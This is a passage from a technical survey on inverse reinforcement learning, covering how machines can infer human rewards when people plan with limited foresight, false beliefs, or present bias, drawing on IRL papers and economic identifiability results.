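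Other recent work keeps the form of the planner fixed and varies only a few of its parameters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first watches unguided demonstrations, in which people may have neglected some features of the task. It then asks for another batch of demonstrations that focus on those features. The robot assumes the same reward function throughout, but uses a separate rationality constant for each feature in each batch. In the later batch, the constant is high for the features it asked about and low for the rest. This method accounts for uneven attention, a common human failing, without requiring thousands of tasks with known rewards, but the designers had to identify the failing themselves.

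## Fixing the planner's structure and learning its details

Designers can specify part of the planner and learn the rest, taking the form of human planning from psychology and the details from behaviour. For example, they might assume that people look a limited number of steps ahead, and have the machine estimate that number from what people do.

Psychologists have evidence for some of these forms from laboratory tasks, where the experimenter sets the reward for each choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study in which models that searched only part of the way ahead explained people's choices better than a model that considered every step. It also cites evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure, and that the prospect of a large loss can stop them from thinking further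 along a path.

### What to fix and what to leave open

Each part of the planner that designers leave open gives the machine another way to explain the same action. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) leaves only one part open. It replaces the single rationality constant β in the usual formula for noisy rationality with a function β(s), so that a person can choose more carefully in some states than in others.

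Suppose a person splits their choices 73–27 in one situation and 95–5 in another. If β is the same in both, the observer can conclude that the difference in value is about three times as large in the second situation. If β can take any value in each situation, the person may simply have been more careful the second time, and the observer learns only which option they prefer in each. Holding β constant allows the comparison, but the result will be wrong if the person's care did vary. Designers can compromise by requiring β to be similar in similar situations.

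A fixed structure also lets a machine learn from much less data. The planning network of Shah and colleagues learned from what each simulated person would do in at least 784,000 situations. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person in a road-crossing game, using a median of about 4,500 recorded states per person. The tasks were different, and Kim and colleagues' program could also train in a simulator, but few real people will ever supply as much data as Shah and colleagues used.

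### Learning what a person wrongly believes

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume a fixed model of how a person plans and learn what the person believes about the world. They assume that people are noisily rational but may be wrong about the effects of their actions, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. This addresses Filan's objection that many human errors come from false beliefs.

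In the earlier notation, the planner D stays fixed and the machine learns the version of the world model w that the person has in mind. Writing B for the transition probabilities the person believes in, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = Σ B(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Here the reward r can also depend on the next state, and V(s′) is the value the person expects from that state onwards. The machine first observes the person doing several tasks with known rewards, and searches for the beliefs B that make the observed actions most probable. It then holds those beliefs fixed to infer what the person is trying to do in new tasks.

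One training task is too few, because if the training data only shows someone walking to the bakery, the machine can fit every step with the belief that any action leads straight there. With several destinations, the same beliefs have to explain the trips to all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the machine to beliefs in which each action has a result that some real action could produce. This helped when the simulated person's beliefs were close to the truth.

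Knowing the rewards also matters. In a grid simulation, a rival method that learned the rewards and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that not knowing them usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

They then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program searched for physics settings under which their play would have made more sense, and chose ones that made the game run more slowly than the real one.

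To help the player, the program used these settings to work out, at each moment, where the player expected the spacecraft to go next. It then chose the real action that came closest to taking it there. For example, if a player thinks one engine burst will slow the craft by 4 metres per second, but the burst only slows it by 2, the program has to supply more thrust. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7, up from 2.75 without help.

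The players' improvement is better evidence than a good fit to their past actions, because the program had to act on its inferences. But the improvement doesn't establish that the players held false beliefs, since someone with slow reactions would also play as if the game ran more slowly than it does, and the same help might suit them. The physics model had only seven adjustable numbers, and Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways to rule out false explanations.

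### Starting from likely policies

Noisy rationality treats each choice as independent of the others, which is why a machine using it inferred a preference from the student's habit of starting each paper one month ahead. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) avoids this by assigning probabilities to whole policies. Each person follows one policy across all their choices, so someone who makes a mistake once is likely to make it again. The designers fix the prior over policies, and the machine uses Bayes' rule within a single episode to learn which policy a particular person follows.

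For example, suppose people usually adopt the better habit, so the machine gives an 80% prior probability to the habit that suits the student's preferences and 20% to the other one. A student with either habit departs from it 10% of the time. If it is already known that the student would be better off starting two months ahead, one late start raises the probability the machine gives to the one-month habit from 20% to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%. The machine can then predict this mistake without concluding that the student prefers to start late.

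If the machine isn't told what the student wants, ten late starts favour a preference for starting late by 4 to 1. That ratio comes entirely from the prior and would be the same after a hundred late starts. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the ratio after ten would be about 22,000 to 1. A prior over policies therefore makes the machine less confident in a wrong answer, but more observations of the same habit don't lead it to the right one.

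Laidlaw and Dragan report that their model predicted people's behaviour and collaborated with people as well as models trained by imitation did, while using far less data. These results cover only prediction and collaboration, so the model would still need to be tested on inferring goals before being used for that.

### Inferring how much a person computes

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024) fix the planning procedure and infer a computation budget, which limits how long the procedure runs before the person acts. Consider a chess player who takes a pawn and loses their queen three moves later. A machine that assumes unlimited planning must conclude that the player wanted the pawn more than the queen, or that their hand slipped. A machine that infers a budget of two moves can conclude that the player wanted to win and didn't see the trap. It will also predict that this player will fall for other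 deep traps and avoid shallow ones, whereas random slips would occur at any depth.

The budget can apply to a person, a group or a single journey. Kim and colleagues report that a 2021 study by Tian and colleagues inferred such a limit from driving data. The study held the limit constant within each trajectory, which Tian and colleagues acknowledged as a shortcoming.

The largest test of limited foresight used the same horizon for everybody. Barnes and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to Google Maps data to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Their model had a receding horizon of ten steps, which moves forward with the traveller. According to Rawat and Rust, the reward function had 360 million parameters and the data covered 110 million trips. Ziebart and colleagues, by comparison, had data from 25 taxi drivers. The model's recommendations improved route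 quality by 16–24% globally, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of IRL in the real world.

The project shows that IRL with a simple limit on planning can work at the scale of a commercial product. But the 16–24% gain is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure what the ten-step horizon contributed. Kim and colleagues report that this horizon predicted routes at least as well as an infinite one, but this doesn't show that travellers plan ten steps ahead.

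### Letting foresight change from moment to moment

Kim and colleagues allow planning depth to vary within a single trip. A pedestrian might look far ahead on an empty pavement and only a step or two ahead with a car approaching. Their method, State-Conditional Adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL), builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues used in the crawling "ant" experiment.

In AIRL, a policy generates actions and a program called the discriminator learns to tell them apart from a person's actions. The discriminator contains a reward function, which learns to assign higher rewards to what the person does. The policy then trains to increase its reward, which makes its actions more like the person's, and the two steps repeat. Standard AIRL assumes that the person takes all future rewards into account.

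SC-AIRL keeps one reward function but trains several policies on it, one for each planning depth h. Each policy adds up the rewards over the next h steps:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1)

For everything after that, it relies on a critic, a small network that estimates the remaining reward. A discount factor alone couldn't replace the critic, because it shrinks distant rewards but never drops them from the sum.

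A third component, the router, looks at the current state and gives each depth a probability p(h | s). The predicted behaviour is the weighted average of the policies:

π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) πₕ(a | s)

Suppose the depth-2 policy would wait at the kerb 70% of the time and the depth-10 policy 20% of the time. If the router gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the model predicts that the person will wait 50% of the time.

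Kim and colleagues train the reward and the policies first, with equal weight on every depth. They then freeze both and fit the router to the person's actions. Training everything together gave less accurate predictions.

A policy with a depth of 2 still takes later steps into account, because its critic estimates what happens after the first two. Kim and colleagues show that if the critics were perfect, the signal that trains a policy would be correct on average at any depth. The policies differ because the critics learn from limited experience, and h sets how much each policy depends on its critic. Kim and colleagues therefore call the inferred depth a "proxy for foresight".

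### Results from pedestrians and drivers

The first dataset comes from 52 people who played 5,803 episodes of a game in which they had 30 seconds to cross roads on a map. They scored points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost points for being hit by a car. At each step they could wait or move in one of four directions. The model's depth could be 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps.

The second dataset, which Lee and colleagues published in 2024, comes from 47 people who tried to overtake other cars on a three-lane road in a driving simulator. Their score rose with the square of their speed. They drove 4,089 episodes, 72% of which ended in a collision. The model could look 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps ahead, which corresponds to 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

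Kim and colleagues fitted a model to each participant and tested it on road layouts or traffic scenarios held back from training. The table gives the percentage of participants' actions that each model had ranked as most likely.

| Model | Foresight | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | Considers all future rewards | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| Single-depth AIRL | One depth throughout | 61.0 | 65.4 |
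| Episode-AIRL | A mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| SC-AIRL | A mix of depths that changes with the state | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | None: copies actions without a reward | 68.9 | 79.4 |

SC-AIRL predicted better than every other method that learned a reward. For the pedestrians, more than half of its gain over Standard AIRL came from switching to a single short depth, and varying the depth by state added 3 points over Episode-AIRL. For the drivers, nearly half of the gain came from varying the depth by state. Episode-AIRL has as many parameters as SC-AIRL, so model size doesn't explain the difference between them.

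In the held-out scenarios, drivers left the controls alone 79.4% of the time, so a program that always predicted "no action" would match the accuracy of behaviour cloning and beat that of SC-AIRL by more than 7 points. The pedestrian results are more informative because the most common action, moving forward, made up only 41% of their actions.

SC-AIRL also behaved more like the pedestrians when it played the game itself. Standard AIRL waited 15.5 percentage points less often than the pedestrians did, and SC-AIRL reduced the gap to 4.9 points, but it needed about four times as much computing per round of training.

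### What better predictions say about the reward

Behaviour cloning predicted people's actions best even though it inferred no reward, so accurate predictions can't show that an inferred reward is right. Kim and colleagues don't claim they can, and treat the reward as a description of a person within one environment rather than the person's true reward. They don't use it in environments that work differently, so they give up the main advantage AIRL showed in the ant experiment.

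They instead checked for consistency by comparing the rewards that SC-AIRL and Standard AIRL gave to the same actions in the same states. The average correlation was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement up to scale. Between two runs of SC-AIRL, the correlations were about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the planner altered the reward only a little more than running the same program again.

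This shows that the result is fairly stable, but two methods with the same assumptions can produce the same wrong answer. Both used the same kind of discriminator, and both trained their policies with an extra, hand-written reward. In the crossing game, this reward gave up to 100 points for reaching the other side and deducted points for colliding or running out of time, so the researchers had given the machine part of the goal from the start. The high correlations also suggest that better predictions changed what the machine inferred about people's wants much less than they changed its accuracy.

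A second comparison gives somewhat stronger support. Kim and colleagues sorted the pedestrians' situations into ten kinds by whether the person was on a road and how close the nearest car was. The inferred reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting in all ten, although people waited more often than they moved forward in six of them. The reward is therefore more than a copy of the policy. The result fits the natural interpretation that people wanted to cross and waited because of the cars, but it doesn't rule out others.

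Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depths with questionnaire answers. Pedestrians whose depth varied less from state to state reported more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30. After controlling for their scores in the game, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. Simulated pedestrians whose mix of depths never changed with the state produced a similar correlation, so the link may not come from adjusting foresight to the situation.

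Drivers who reported acting more on impulse shifted their planning depth more when they came close to another car. The correlation was 0.42 after controlling for score, but estimates of each driver's shift agreed only weakly between training runs. Even a reliable link between planning depth and personality would support the account of planning without showing that the inferred reward is right.

### Testing a structure on new behaviour

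The main objection to this middle position is that a program whose planner has the wrong structure will fit people's errors by adjusting whatever parts it can learn. Suppose a pedestrian refuses to cross because they think a distant car is moving faster than it is. SC-AIRL cannot represent that belief, so it has to attribute the refusal to the person's foresight or their reward. The method of Reddy and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it would infer a false belief where the person had only a limited ability to plan. They acknowledge that people who know exactly how the world works may still plan with a simplified version of it because the full calculation is too hard. How much such a mistake distorts the inferred reward depends on the case, and more data of the same kind may not correct it.

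Defenders of the approach can reply that researchers can test planner structures by fitting several to the same people and comparing how well each predicts held-out behaviour. In each training run, SC-AIRL gave a higher probability than Standard AIRL to the held-out actions of at least 51 of the 52 pedestrians. This is good evidence against the full-horizon planner in Standard AIRL, and a designer who simply assumed noisy rationality would not have found it.

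The test is better at rejecting poor structures than at choosing between good ones. Kim and colleagues tried three mathematical forms for the router, and two of them predicted pedestrians' actions equally well. In runs that used all the pedestrian data, they also replaced the depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The new set fitted people's actions slightly better, but results from the two sets agreed only moderately on which people planned further ahead (correlation 0.69).

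Choosing a router by predictive accuracy can change the psychological conclusion. The router that gave the pedestrians' held-out actions the highest probability had stopped training early. With that router, the correlation between anxiety and variation in depth almost disappeared (−0.08). Kim and colleagues accepted slightly worse predictions and trained the router for longer because its estimates of depth were then more consistent between runs.

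Shah and colleagues' experiment is a more serious warning, because the rewards inferred with the best-predicting learned planner were almost useless. Fixing the planner's structure gives some protection by ruling out many of the planners that could fit any reward. But the protection depends on how accurately the structure describes people, which can't be fully established by checking the planner's predictions.

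Part of the difficulty is that held-out episodes resemble the training episodes. Two structures can make the same predictions for every road in the dataset but different ones once conditions change, so a stronger test would change the conditions deliberately. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same person under time pressure. If the model has separated foresight from preferences correctly, the inferred planning depth should fall while the inferred reward stays the same. If the reward changes too, the model probably hasn't separated them correctly, unless the person wants different things when in a hurry.

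A test like this could improve the account of how people plan, but designers would still need a normative assumption about which limits on planning count as mistakes.

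## What extra assumptions or data can pin down the planner

Economists faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did. They wanted to predict how people would respond to policies nobody had tried, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark. To do that, they needed an account of the preferences behind people's past choices as well as records of the choices themselves.

Their standard model, dynamic discrete choice, gives essentially the same formula as noisy rationality but explains the noise differently. It assumes that people always choose the option that is best for them, and that the economist sees only some of their reasons. If someone takes the bus on 73% of mornings and drives on the rest, the model assumes they had a good reason each time they drove, such as a heavy bag. A machine that assumes noisy rationality would treat the drives as mistakes. Both accounts fit the same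 choices, so even a complete solution to the economists' problem would not show which choices were mistakes.

### Patience, beliefs and rewards

Rawat and Rust describe a decision maker by a discount factor, a reward function and a set of beliefs about what each action leads to, which together determine the policy. Between 1993 and 2002, several researchers proved that nobody can recover all three from the policy without further restrictions, because the policy contains too few numbers. With 10 states and two actions, it contains only 10 independent probabilities, one for each state. By Rawat and Rust's count, the discount factor, rewards and beliefs contain 1 + 10 + 200 = 211 numbers.

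Suppose a worker can accept or decline an unpleasant shift today, and the pay arrives next month. Declining is worth 0, and the worker is noisily rational with β = 1. An observer knows from other choices that the pay would be worth 10 units if it came immediately. The worker accepts 27% of the time, so accepting is worth 1 unit less than declining.

A patient worker, who values next month's pay at 90% of its immediate value, would behave like this if the shift itself were worth −10, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. An impatient worker, who values it at only 50%, would behave the same way if the shift were worth −6, because 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1. We could not tell them apart even by watching them answer the same offer a thousand times. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help them, because if the employer paid on the day, the patient worker would accept half of the shifts and the impatient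 worker 98%.

Now suppose the employer raises the pay to 12 units and changes nothing else. Accepting is now worth 0.8 to the patient worker, who accepts 69% of the time, and 0 to the impatient worker, who accepts 50% of the time. The two extra units of pay raise the value of accepting by 2γ, so the observer can work out γ from the change in how often the worker accepts, then solve for the worker's dislike of the shift.

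This step assumes that something changes the person's future rewards but not their present ones, which economists call an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, showed that each exclusion restriction gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor. The worker's equation has one solution. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), more complicated problems can have several solutions, but only a finite number.

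Prices and wages change often, so real data can supply such restrictions, but the observer has to be right about what stayed the same. If the better-paid shifts are also harder, acceptance will rise less than it would if all shifts were equally hard, and the observer will mistake the difficulty for impatience. Abbring and Daljord found that exclusion restrictions rule out some patterns of choice, so data can sometimes show that a restriction is wrong.

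A difference in beliefs can also look like a difference in patience. A third worker might be perfectly patient and value the shift at −6, but expect the employer to pay only half the time. This worker would accept 27% of shifts at the old pay and 50% at the new one, exactly like the impatient worker. Economists usually exclude this possibility by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the employer always pays, an observer who makes this assumption will wrongly conclude that the sceptical worker is impatient. A bank guarantee would reveal the error, because at the old pay it would raise the sceptical worker's acceptance rate to 98% and leave the impatient worker's at 27%.

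Rational expectations is a demanding assumption for value learning. It is false for the student with the late paper.

### Knowing what one action is worth

The example also assumed that declining was worth 0. Economists call an action whose reward is known an anchor. If the observer knows the discount factor and the person's beliefs, and has an anchor in every state, they can solve for all the unknown rewards, because there are exactly as many of these as independent probabilities in the policy.

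Some situations include an action whose reward can naturally be fixed in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in paid instalments. Readers could stop at any time, and the researchers assumed that stopping had a reward of zero. This let them separate how much a reader enjoyed the current chapter from how much they looked forward to later ones.

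*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends the method to cases where some average of rewards is known but the reward for any single action is not. For example, historical medical records might show how well patients in each condition do on average under standard care. The paper proves that if the planner is noisily rational and its discount factor is known, one such average for every state is enough to single out a reward function.

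A unique answer can still be wrong. Noisy rationality can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, so the method will return exactly one reward function even for a person who plans completely differently, and the fit won't reveal the problem. Rawat and Rust also warn that a mistaken anchor can leave the fit perfect while predictions for a new environment fail. Suppose the anchor sets the value of stopping a story at zero, but readers who stop halfway feel cheated. Stopping is then worth less than zero, by an amount that varies from chapter to chapter, and the model's estimates for the chapters will be wrong as a result.

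### Watching the same person in different environments

Without an anchor, even an observer who knows exactly how a person plans can't recover their rewards from one environment. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

A noisily rational person with reward function r′ has the same policy as one with r. For instance, suppose boarding a train lowers someone's reward by 9 units, every action at the destination raises it by 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The loss and the discounted gain cancel, so the person behaves as if neither existed.

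They no longer cancel if the environment changes. If half the trains break down before leaving, the discounted bonus is worth only 4.5 on average, and the person boards less often. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the rewards up to a constant.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the machine choose the environments for demonstrations. It first tries each available environment, then requests demonstrations in those most likely to provide new information. In simulations, it learned an equally transferable reward function from up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. A robotics laboratory could use the method by changing an object's weight or friction between demonstrations,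 and a driving simulator could change the road conditions.

These results concern rewards and take the planner as given. Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the demonstrator falls short of this, their guarantee includes an additional error proportional to the shortfall. Varied environments don't remove the need for an assumption about planning, because a person who always misjudges friction in the same way will do so in every version of the laboratory task.

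### Choices made in advance

So far the worker's impatience has been a single number. To allow for people who change their minds, economists often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler relative of hyperbolic discounting. It counts today's rewards in full and multiplies rewards t months away by bγᵗ, where the extra factor b is below 1 for someone who gives special weight to the present.

The impatient worker valued next month's pay at half what it would be worth today. That could mean b = 1 and γ = 0.5, where the worker is equally impatient about every month of delay, or b = 0.56 and γ = 0.9, where the worker is patient except when choosing between today and later. Only the product bγ affects the decision about today's shift.

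In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) examined whether exclusion restrictions can separate the two discount factors. They proved that without such restrictions, every pair of values fits the choices perfectly, each with its own reward function. With two restrictions, only a finite number of pairs remain, each still with one reward function. The maximum number of pairs depends on the number of periods or states.

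This guarantee is weaker in practice. Abbring and colleagues found that a realistic amount of data gives a precise estimate of the product but poor estimates of the separate factors, because the factors are nearly interchangeable in the equations. They illustrated this with simulations of a three-period choice. They also studied margarine purchases, but the 2025 version omits those results because the authors can no longer access the data. Their proof covers only sophisticated planners and doesn't readily extend to those who are partly naive.

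They recommend looking instead for preference reversals, like the earlier one between $100 and $110. The same approach works for the shift if we ask the worker today to commit to one two months from now, with the pay arriving a month after that. If b = 0.56 and γ = 0.9, accepting is worth about 1.35, and the worker agrees 79% of the time. If b = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is worth −0.25, and the worker agrees 44% of the time. The present-biased worker signs up in advance for most of the shifts they would turn down on the day.

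Such data are available for real people, and they are especially informative when people choose to restrict their own future choices. Someone who locks away their savings gets no immediate benefit from doing so, so a natural explanation is that they expect to overspend otherwise. But someone who has the same bias and is unaware of it would see no need to lock their savings away.

### When the discount function is already known

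Even if researchers have measured exactly how someone discounts the future, they might still be unable to say what that person would choose with more patience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, proves this for noisily rational versions of the naive and sophisticated planners described earlier, and of resolute planners, who keep to the plan that looked best at the start.

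Their example is a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising on the next step −16, the benefits one step later 30, and going home at any point 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the three steps have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats going home. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. The resolute planner joins and exercises, the naive one joins and goes home, and the sophisticated one never joins.

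We can change the rewards so that buying a membership is worth 14 and both options at the gym are worth 30 less than before (−46 for exercising and −30 for going home). Going home without joining is still worth 0. Joining then brings 15 more units immediately and 30 fewer on the next step, which has a weight of 1/2, so the changes cancel. The naive and the sophisticated planner both behave exactly as before.

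A machine might advise this person as a patient friend would, using exponential discounting with γ = 0.9. With the original rewards, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so the machine should encourage it. With the changed rewards, it is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1, so the person should stay at home. The machine can't infer from the person's behaviour which advice is right, even if it is given k and told whether the person is naive.

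Skalse and Abate proved that this problem arises in nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps. Unless the person and the machine give the same relative weight to the next step, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour from the person but a different best policy for the machine. The proof assumes unlimited data from a single environment and no anchor. An observer who knows that going home is worth 0 from anywhere can rule out the changed rewards. Varied environments might also help, but the earlier identifiability proofs that Skalse and Abate review all assume exponential discounting.

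The result most weakens the hope that a more realistic planner alone will reveal what people want. Correcting a bias requires working out what the person would do with a different planner, and behaviour produced by the biased planner may not be enough to determine that.

### People who are still learning

Most methods assume that a person's planner does not change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what is good for them, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The machine sees the person's choices but not how much they enjoyed each one.

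One version assumes only that the person is a "no-regret" learner. This means that the gap between their total reward and what they would have earned by always choosing the best option may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of choices. If the gap is at most 2√T after T choices, for example, the person loses an average of up to 0.2 per choice over the first 100 choices and up to 0.02 per choice over the first 10,000.

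This is enough to identify the best option. If a machine always recommends the person's most recent choice, its total shortfall exceeds the person's by at most 1, the largest possible shortfall from a single choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a similar bound for problems with several states.

But the assumption isn't enough to infer how much better the best option is. For any method of inference, there is a no-regret learner for whom the error in the inferred rewards never shrinks towards zero. A viewer who ends up watching almost only thrillers may find them slightly or vastly better than comedies, and the same ambiguity arises for the perfectly rational people in Chan and colleagues' proof.

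In the other version, the person is noisily rational given their current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the truth. The machine can then infer the rewards from how often the person has made each choice, as if the person had never been learning. Suppose that thrillers are really worth 1 unit more than comedies, and that a viewer with β = 1 chooses evenly for the first 100 films and then picks thrillers 73% of the time. The machine infers a difference of about 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method, assuming that the machine knows β and the sum of the rewards. It remains a matter of conjecture whether some method can reliably match the person's eventual policy, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions.

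Both versions replace a detailed planner with the assumption that people eventually learn from experience. That is plausible for films, where viewers find out within two hours whether they chose well. The student who starts every paper a month ahead violates the assumption, because their shortfall grows by 1 unit every term. The assumption also fails for decisions people make only once or twice, such as choosing a career.

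### Limits on how badly people choose

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also avoids writing a full planner. Its method takes demonstrations from several people who share a reward function, and a limit ε for each person on how far their behaviour can fall short of the best possible. It keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

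Suppose the only choice is between cake and salad, whose rewards are positive and add up to 1. One person picks cake 70% of the time, and their average reward is at most 0.2 below that of the better option. If salad is better, they lose 0.7 times the difference on average, so salad can be better by at most 0.29. If cake is better, they lose 0.3 times the difference, so cake can be better by at most 0.67. A second person always picks cake and falls short by at most 0.05, so salad can be better by at most 0.05. Together, their choices and these limits rule out a strong preference for salad.

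The central assumption is that the declared limits never exclude the true reward function. Under this assumption, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues proved that each new demonstrator either shrinks the set of possible reward functions or leaves it unchanged. They measured the remaining error by how far a perfect demonstrator could fall short under any reward function still in the set. This error is small if some mixture of the observed behaviour is close to perfect and has small declared limits. It can also be small when nobody is close to perfect, if the demonstrators are varied enough to expose each seriously wrong reward function and some of the limits are nearly exact.

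They also constructed cases in which two standard methods keep a fixed error while their own error bound becomes as small as desired. One method assumes noisy rationality with a different β for each person, and the other ranks the demonstrators.

The set never shrinks to a single reward function, because one that gives everything the same reward always remains, and the machine needs another rule to avoid choosing it. It is also hard to know how far short of the best choice each person might fall, which is what sets the limits. If the person who always picks cake is giving in to temptation, and salad is really worth 0.7 and cake 0.3, they fall short by 0.4, so a limit of 0.05 would exclude their true reward function. An employer who tests its staff might know roughly how far each one falls short, but few people could give such a number for their own lives, and someone else's demonstrations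 are of little use for learning one person's tastes.

### Experiments in which payment sets the reward

An experimenter who pays people according to their results knows most of what they want during the task. Researchers can then learn from people's choices how they plan. They can use that model of planning to interpret choices where the reward is unknown, as in the 2019 method, which learns a planner from tasks with known rewards.

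Some activities outside the laboratory come close to this. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues examined where professional tennis players aim their serves. The researchers assumed that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it 0. By fixing the reward and placing some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. If they had assumed rational expectations, they would have ruled out any difference between those beliefs and the truth.

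People may plan differently when nobody is paying them. A player who is good at judging serves may still be bad at judging mortgages. Payment also sets only part of the reward, since participants may be bored or want to impress the experimenter.

Knowing someone's reward, and that their beliefs about familiar situations are accurate, may not be enough to predict what they will do in a new one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for AI systems that act optimally according to an internal model of the world. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two internal models are consistent with everything the system has done so far, but they imply different best treatments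 for these patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system's preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. The argument would also apply to a doctor who met the same assumptions.

### Recording what people look up

Psychologists can also use process tracing, which means collecting evidence about a decision while a person is making it. In a task called Mouselab-MDP, which Callaway, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues have used in several studies, participants plan a route through a small network of locations. The reward at each location stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and each click has a cost. The clicks show what each participant looked up, in what order, and when they stopped.

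Suppose a participant takes a route that starts with a gain of 5 and ends with a loss of 20. From their moves alone, we can't tell whether they planned only one step ahead or didn't mind the loss. If they never clicked on the last location, they couldn't have known about the loss, so the route isn't evidence of whether they minded it. If they clicked on it and went there anyway, short-sightedness is a much less likely explanation. Without the clicks, we would have to guess which of these happened, as when a program infers planning depth from pedestrians' actions.

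Callaway and colleagues found that people adapt what they look up to the structure of the task. The participants' searches broadly resembled those of a planner that weighs the benefit of each click against its cost, but differed in systematic ways. The resemblance supports modelling people as planners with limited resources, and the differences are a reason to keep some of the model's details open.

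The records show which information a person had, but not how they combined it. Two participants can click on the same locations and weigh the results differently. The task also makes people click to consider an outcome, and they may plan differently when they can consider one without paying for it. Outside the laboratory, eye movements and web searches could provide similar records, but an observer would rarely know which of the things a person looked at affected the decision. Collecting such records would also seriously intrude on privacy.

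Response times are easier to collect. People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. Response times can help where choices alone give only the product of β and a difference in value, as Xing found for perceptual judgements. But a person may also be slow because they are tired or careful, so the observer needs a model of how values affect response times, which is another part of the planner to get right.

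### Asking people

People can also describe their own planning. The student could say, before starting, when they expect to finish. Comparing a few of these forecasts with the actual dates would reveal the planning fallacy directly, instead of leaving researchers to infer it from late nights. Statements about expectations are among the most useful additions because researchers can check them against events, and they take very little effort to collect. Asking the workers what they expected would also have distinguished the sceptical one from the impatient one.

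Nobody can check statements about mistakes in the same way. A person who skips the gym may say that evening that they should have gone, then say at the gym door the next day that going is a waste of time. Skalse and Abate note that when preferences change over time, there is no single clear sense in which one policy is better than another. Both of the person's opinions are sincere, and the machine needs a normative assumption to choose between them, as it did with the cake eater's regret.

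### How researchers could test the additions

The proofs show that modest additions are enough to pin down the planner when certain assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold for people. Much of the experimental work on inferring rewards has used simulated demonstrators. An experiment could test the additions on people by paying participants according to a reward function that the researchers know and the machine doesn't. The machine would first infer the rewards from choices alone. The researchers would then add one kind of evidence at a time, such as a changed environment, choices made in advance, records of what participants looked up, or forecasts, and measure how much closer the inferred rewards came to the true ones.

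The experiment would also have to test whether a planner learned in one task works in another. Participants might play a route-planning game and then manage a budget. The machine would use what it learned about their planning in the game to infer their rewards in the budget task. If it succeeded for most people with a few hours of data, that would strongly support learning the planner. If each new task required new examples with known rewards, designers would have to write more of the planner themselves.

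A successful result would still apply only to tasks in which payment defines the right answer. For the student's paper or the gym, researchers could show people what the machine inferred and ask whether they agree, then ask again a year later. If a person's settled judgement is the right standard, stable agreement would be good evidence that the inference was useful to them.

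## How much error a wrong planning model causes

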